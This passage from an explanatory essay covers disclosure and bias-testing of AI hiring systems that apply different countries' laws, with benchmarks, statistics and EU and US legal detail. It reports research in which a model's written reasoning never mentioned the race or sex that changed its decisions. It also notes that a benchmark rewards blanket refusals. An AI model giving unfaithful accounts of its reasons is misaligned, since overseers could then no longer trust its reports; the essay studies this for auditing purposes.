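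The wording also avoids a constitutional problem. The US government can generally require companies to disclose facts, but courts have struck down requirements to take a position on controversial subjects. "The system ignored graduation year" is a factual disclosure, whereas a mandatory statement that the system "puts equity ahead of accuracy" would make the company take the government's side in a dispute.

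The rejected applicant needs a separate message. The employer could write:

> We did not shortlist you for the Denver post. Software ranked the applicants on their experience and a written exercise, and a recruiter chose from the top of the list. You can ask what information about you the software used, correct any mistakes, and ask a trained person to reconsider the decision.

This tells her what she can do, which matters more to her than how the software works. For example, she could discover that the system missed six years of her experience because her CV listed them in an unusual format.

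The system should keep a log for the regulator of the original request, the criterion it dropped, the version of the rule, the place of work and any later correction to that place. The log will show when a recruiter asked for something that may be illegal. Some employers may prefer a tool that keeps no such record, but Colorado's three-year record-keeping requirement makes that harder.

### Too many notices

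There is good evidence that people don't read terms of service. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. The FTC is therefore right not to accept a disclosure that almost nobody sees.

Users may stop reading a notice that appears constantly. The Denver notice is 74 words long and takes about 20 seconds to read. A recruiter who saw it on 60 rankings a day would need 20 minutes to read it every time, so they would presumably stop after the first few and could miss the one notice that mattered.

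If local rules change 3% of a system's answers, labelling every answer "local law may have affected this result" is irrelevant 97 times out of 100. A label is worth reading if it appears only on the altered answers. The system can show the full notice the first time a rule affects a vacancy and a single line after that, such as "Graduation year ignored: details". It should show the full notice again if the rule changes.

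To label only the altered answers, though, the system has to identify them. This is easy when a filter deletes a sentence or the software removes a column of data before the model sees it. When an instruction influenced the ranking, the provider can run the model with and without the instruction and compare the results, which takes roughly twice the computation. Even then, some differences will be random. If the provider trained the rule into the model's weights, there may be no unaltered version to compare it with, which is another reason to keep local rules out of the weights. Asking the model whether the rule affected its answer is a poor substitute, because a model's account of its own reasons can be wrong.

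When a behaviour affects every answer, such as ignoring protected characteristics by default, one clear statement to the deployer during setup is probably better than a label on each answer. The deployer should have to confirm the statement.

### When the law forbids a notice

Some governments that order companies to remove content also forbid them to disclose it. India's rules on blocking online content require strict confidentiality about the requests and what companies do in response. In February 2024 the social network X withheld accounts and posts in India on government orders. X said publicly that it disagreed with the orders but could not legally publish them.

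OpenAI has committed to marking each legally required omission and has published no exception for cases where the law requires secrecy. If a country forbade the marking, OpenAI would have to break the law, break its commitment or withdraw the function.

A provider may still be able to post a standing notice that the law restricts some answers in a country, since this reveals no particular order. The United States lets companies that receive secret national security demands publish the number in broad bands, such as 0 to 499, and a provider could report its omissions the same way. Both options are second best because someone reading a particular answer learns little from them. If a government forbids even a general notice, the provider can treat the secrecy as one more reason to doubt that the rule is legitimate.

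A notice can also endanger the person who reads it. If a man in Kampala asks for advice about travelling with his boyfriend, a label saying that the system removed information about same-sex relationships would stay in his chat history, where a relative or a police officer could find it. A label saying "The system can't help with part of this request because of local law" is safer, although it doesn't meet OpenAI's promise to name the type of information. A provider should be able to use the vaguer wording where precise wording could get somebody arrested.

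### Whether disclosure makes unfair treatment acceptable

A disclosure can remove deception without removing discrimination, which is a separate wrong. The ACLU cites a 1973 Supreme Court case about the *Pittsburgh Press*, which printed job advertisements in separate columns for men and women. The meaning of the columns was obvious to readers, but the court upheld an order against them because they assisted illegal discrimination in hiring.

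Similarly, a letting agency that announced "we rank tenants by religion" would be honest but would still break the law in most American housing. The announcement might even make things worse by discouraging people from applying.

Disclosure can also weaken the discloser's restraint. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A deployer that has posted a notice about its hiring software may also feel less need to check the results. The experiment involved individuals and small sums, so this is only a reason for caution.

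Disclosure helps people more when they can act on it. The insurer in Texas can switch to another model once it knows that the first one ignores sex. The rejected applicant in Denver can't choose which software an employer uses, and learning that a model ranked her low doesn't help her by itself. The attorneys general are therefore right to defend laws about discrimination as well as laws about notice. Colorado's new act relies on human review for much of its protection, but employers have to provide it only as far as is commercially reasonable. An employer that rejects 5,000 applicants a month could argue that reviewing them all would cost too much, and the act doesn't set a number.

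## Testing the system under each set of rules

A notice that the system did not use graduation year may be false, so someone has to check it. A model with local overrides can fail in three ways: by picking the wrong country's rule, by producing an output that breaks the right rule, or by applying an override to people it wasn't meant for. Each failure needs its own test, because a system might correctly identify a job as being in Johannesburg and still fail to apply the employer's equity plan.

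### Matched tests

A matched test submits the same file twice with one detail changed, so any difference in the result comes from that detail or from chance. Economists developed the method to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* is modeled on an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with typically white names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically black names.

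When a model follows several countries' rules, the tester has to vary the place of work as well as the candidate's group, because the correct result depends on the combination of the two.

| Place of work and settings | What should happen when only the candidate's race changes |
|---|---|
| Chicago | Nothing |
| Johannesburg, with an equity plan that gives a preference | The preference in the plan, for the people it covers |
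| Johannesburg, with no plan supplied | Nothing, and the system says that it has no plan |
| No place given | Nothing, and the system asks for the place |

The files should include applicants who are easy to misclassify, such as a Zimbabwean who naturalised in 2010 and usually falls outside South Africa's designated groups.

A test of rule selection also needs correct answers, which a lawyer should write down for each vacancy before anyone runs the system. Wang and Suresh's language audit showed which country models assume, but its prompts had no correct country. The most useful vacancies have conflicting signals, such as a job in Denver that a recruiter in Texas advertises in Spanish. The tester should then check the log to see which rule the system retrieved. The ranking alone can mislead, because a system that applied Illinois law in Colorado would often produce the same shortlist as one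 that applied the right law.

To look for leaks, the tester runs requests from other countries with the override on and then off, and repeats the run with it off to measure random variation. If none of *n* requests leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. In the earlier example, the override leaked into 0.5% of other countries' requests, so a fifth of the rankings using South African preferences were for jobs elsewhere. Reducing that share to about 5% requires a leak rate of 0.1%, and confirming that the rate is that low takes about 3,000 requests without a leak.

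### How many files a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a system selects 50% of one group and 40% of another. The usual formula for the number of files per group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size (the test's power). With *p*₁ = 0.5 and *p*₂ = 0.4, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384 files per group. A slightly more exact version gives 388, so 390 is a sensible target.

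Smaller gaps need far more files. Telling 50% from 45% takes about 1,560 per group, and telling 50% from 48% takes about 9,800.

The total also grows with each country and characteristic. Five countries and four characteristics make 20 comparisons, which require 15,600 files. Across them, a perfectly fair system would produce one false alarm on average. A tester can keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5% by using a stricter threshold for each comparison, but would then need about 730 files per group, or 29,000 in all.

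Matched pairs reduce these numbers, because the formula treats the two groups as unrelated. If only the first group's version of the CV is selected in 12% of pairs, and only the second group's in 2%, the selection rates still differ by ten points, but about 110 pairs are enough to detect the difference. Each pair has to be based on a different CV, because running one CV 110 times under different names mostly shows how the system treats that CV.

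A test can find no gap even when one exists. If a system selects 45% of both groups in a test with 390 unmatched files in each, the true gap could be up to about seven percentage points in either direction. The tester should report that range along with the pass.

### Bias in hiring decisions

The largest recent test shows that the gaps can be small. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gave 14 models 24,024 matched pairs each, based on about 6,000 real American job postings, and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, said yes to only the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and to only the black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. The other 22,628 pairs got the same answer for both names, so they don't show the direction of bias.

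None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine significantly favoured black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3 points, although two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. A test with 390 files per group would probably have missed all of these gaps. They still matter because American law forbids small racial preferences as well as large ones, and a widely used model repeats the same preference across many employers.

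Those models saw only a short posting and a candidate profile. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a model can pass a simple test of this kind and fail a more realistic one. Telling models not to discriminate worked in a simple setting. But when they kept the same instructions and added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap between black and white candidates in one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2% to 11%. Three leading commercial models of the time developed gaps of 6% to 9%.

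The effect was hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the researchers asked for only the top 10% of candidates. When gaps appeared, they consistently favoured black and female candidates, even after the researchers removed every phrase about diversity from the company's description. Current models may behave differently, but a tester should still use the deployer's real prompt, job description and settings.

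A bias of this kind cannot replace South African positive action, because it does not follow an employer's plan and can change with the wording of the prompt. A tester in Johannesburg who saw only that black candidates did better might wrongly conclude that the override was working. Running the same files without the plan would reveal the mistake.

Reading a model's explanations isn't an adequate test. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's race or sex changed, and found that its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

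They had more success changing the model's internal activity. They compared this activity on files from different groups, found the direction in which it differed, and moved the activity for every file to the midpoint along that direction. This kept the gap below 2.5% in all their tests, usually with little loss of general ability. Because the change is made while the model is running, a provider could in principle switch it on for Chicago and off for an employer with an equity plan, but they did not test this.

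### Tests in which equal treatment is wrong

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* reviewed 37 bias tests and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group membership. A system that ignored every South African equity plan could do well on such tests.

The paper's own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 questions. Half the questions in each set call for treating two groups differently, and half call for treating them alike. In one example, a shop that bans headwear may refuse a baseball cap but must consider accommodating a hijab.

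The test uses two scores. Difference awareness is the share of "different" questions on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is *A*/(*A* + *W*), where *A* is the number of "different" questions the model answers correctly and *W* is the number of "alike" questions on which it wrongly picks a group. A model that answers 700 of 1,000 "different" questions correctly and wrongly picks a group on 300 "alike" questions scores 0.7 on both. A model that always recommends equal treatment scores zero on difference awareness.

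Two models with nearly perfect results on older bias tests seldom scored above 0.75 on either difference awareness or contextual awareness. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, so the models also made more distinctions that they shouldn't have made.

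The benchmark can't be reused abroad unchanged. Its legal set contains 66 situations in which American law allowed different treatment at the end of 2024, each in about 15 wordings. In another set, the correct answer favours extra efforts to recruit black Americans into occupations where they are under-represented. That answer fits South African policy better than the EEOC's current position. Testers therefore have to choose which country's rules to apply before marking the answers.

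In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues argued in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on the easier question of equal treatment. They had ten models first decide whether a situation called for different treatment, and then answer. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

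But the first step was often badly wrong. Llama 3 8B classified almost every situation as calling for different treatment, when only half did. GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for 97% of the questions about representation in jobs. An employer in Chicago that adopted the method could end up with more unlawful preferences than before.

The researchers also replaced the models' first-step answers with either the correct answers or their opposites. On two of the four question sets, this had little effect on the final decisions, so a model can evidently be told the right principle and not apply it. A tester can use the same technique on local rules by supplying the correct rule, then a wrong one, and checking whether the ranking changes as it should.

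### EADC and the two legal systems

The closest thing to a published test across jurisdictions appeared in September 2026. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EADC*, tested 24 models on 4,435 questions based on 13 Chinese and EU laws and official guidelines. The questions cover discrimination, fairness, privacy and public values, and in many of them the legal problem is hidden. One is a request for help using people's previous salaries to lower their scores, on the grounds that this "may prioritize reliable users".

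Each question lists points that a good answer must make and things it must not recommend. The share of required points that an answer makes counts for 60% of its score, and avoiding the prohibited recommendations counts for 40%. GPT 5.4 scored 78.5 out of 100, and the weakest model scored 16.5. Scores were generally lowest on fairness questions.

Three legal experts averaged 72.8 on a small sample of the questions. They never recommended anything prohibited, but they made only 55% of the required points, while GPT 5.4 made 67% on the full set. This is weak evidence that GPT 5.4 understands compliance better than lawyers do.

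The formula also scores refusals generously. A model that declined every question would avoid all the prohibited recommendations and score 40, higher than ten of the 24 models. Tests of hiring systems should count refusals separately.

The EADC benchmark mostly measures whether models recognise conduct that both Chinese and EU law restrict. It doesn't test whether they select the right country's rule. The salary question cites both EU and Chinese law but has a single reference answer, so a model can get full marks without identifying whether the user is in the EU or China. The published scores also don't separate the two legal systems. To test selection, a researcher could take questions on which Chinese and EU law differ, ask each one twice with only the country changed, and mark the answers against a separate key for each country.

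### Components that pass separately

A hiring system usually contains more than a model. One program extracts information from CVs, another ranks the candidates, and the employer sets a cut-off. In their review of research and regulation, Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that each part can look unbiased while the combination discriminates.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 10 of the men and 30 of the women have taken a career break of more than a year. The program that reads the CVs records the breaks accurately, so it passes its own test. The ranking program treats men and women with identical files the same, so it passes a matched test. The employer then rejects everyone with a break of more than a year. That leaves 90 men and 70 women, a ratio of 0.78, which is just below the four-fifths threshold.

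A matched test that changes only the applicant's sex is good at finding direct discrimination, but it can't detect indirect discrimination through career breaks, because both versions of the file contain the same break. To find that, the employer has to compare outcomes for real men and women who applied.

Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend testing the whole system before use, after updates and at least every three months, and keeping a log of the software version and cut-offs used for each decision. They didn't measure how well these steps work. But without the log, an employer who finds a gap may never learn which change caused it.

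### Sensitive data and Article 4a

That comparison requires data on group membership, and EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't among them, so an employer can usually compare men with women under the ordinary rules, but comparing ethnic groups is much harder.

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act added Article 4a, which allows companies to use this data to detect and correct bias when it is strictly necessary. The text that Osborne Clarke published sets six conditions:

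1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
2. The company limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
3. Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the company documents that access.
4. The company doesn't pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
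5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not do.

The article covers providers of high-risk systems. Where biases are likely to cause serious harm or unlawful discrimination, it also covers deployers and the providers of other systems and models. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), DLA Piper expects the article to give companies a clearer route to testing recruitment, credit scoring and insurance systems. However, it creates no general duty to test, so a company that would rather not know about a gap can choose not to test for it.

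The first condition is a reason to prefer matched tests, because they use invented applicants and so put no one's privacy at risk. A company should use real ethnic data only for problems that invented applicants can't reveal, such as the effect of career breaks among its own applicants.

The fourth condition makes testing awkward when the provider has the model but the employer has the applicants' data, because the employer can't simply send the provider a list of their ethnic origins. The employer can instead keep the list, get the rankings from the system and compare the two itself. It is less clear whether an outside auditor working for the employer counts as another party.

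In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine civil society groups criticised the article. They argue that pseudonymisation offers weak protection because AI tools can re-identify people, and that the exception will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. They also object that the exception covers systems that are not high-risk, which are harder to supervise because most of the Act's other duties do not apply to them.

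The first objection is persuasive for CVs, since a list of employers and dates can identify someone without a name. The point about supervision is stronger, because the conditions rely heavily on records that a regulator may never ask to see. But refusing all use of the data would leave some discrimination undetected, often harming the people privacy law is meant to protect. Limiting real-data tests to decisions such as those about jobs, loans and housing would answer much of the criticism.

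### France and the United States

French law makes ethnic comparisons especially difficult. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of discrimination may use objective facts but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. Researchers often ask about nationality or parents' birthplace instead, but these are imperfect substitutes. A black applicant whose family comes from Martinique, which is part of France, would look the same in such data as a white applicant from Lyon.

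It is unclear how Article 4a fits with that ruling, so a cautious French employer would rely mainly on matched tests, which French law accepts more readily. Under the criminal code, since 2006, discrimination can be an offence even if the victim applied only to expose it.

American employers have collected data on race and ethnicity, which France restricts. The annual reports that the EEOC has proposed ending count employees by sex, race or ethnicity, and type of job, but they don't count applicants. An employer may have few black employees because it rejected many black applicants or because few applied, so testing a hiring system requires separate applicant records.

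Collecting those records is riskier under the Office of Legal Counsel's theory, because the records could show that a company changed its model to close a racial gap. A multinational company may therefore have detailed racial data in Johannesburg, where its equity plan requires it, some data in Chicago that it is wary of keeping, and almost none in Paris. It can run the same matched test in all three cities, but it can't compare real outcomes the same way.

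### Who can run each test

| Test | Best placed to run it | What they may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the system selects the right rule | Deployer, using its own vacancies | Which rule the system retrieved, unless the provider shares the log |
| Whether matched files get the right result | Deployer, or an auditor with access to the finished product | The cause of any difference |
| Whether real applicants fare differently | Deployer | The model's training and internal activity |
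| Whether an override leaks to other users | Provider | The instructions that each deployer has added |
| Whether the model represents race or sex internally | Provider, or anyone who has the weights | How employers use the model |

Employers need the provider's cooperation for several of these tests and can't count on it. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to obtain annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that the law places no duties on vendors, who can cite trade secrets and decline to take part. In a study they cite, only 5% of employers had posted the required reports.

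A vendor's own assurance is a poor substitute for testing. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites 2020 research which found that vendors' claims about reducing bias often didn't match any technically defensible definition of fairness. An employer should ask for the test files, the number of pairs and the settings, and then run some files of its own.

According to DLA Piper, the amended AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information, technical access and help it needs to comply. If another company takes over as the system's provider, the original provider must offer it targeted access for testing. An employer that only uses the system doesn't get these rights automatically, so it should put them in its contract.

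The contract should also require notice before an update, because a pass applies only to one version of the model under particular settings and laws. The employer in Johannesburg could keep a few hundred matched files and test the new version on them while the old one continues to rank applicants.
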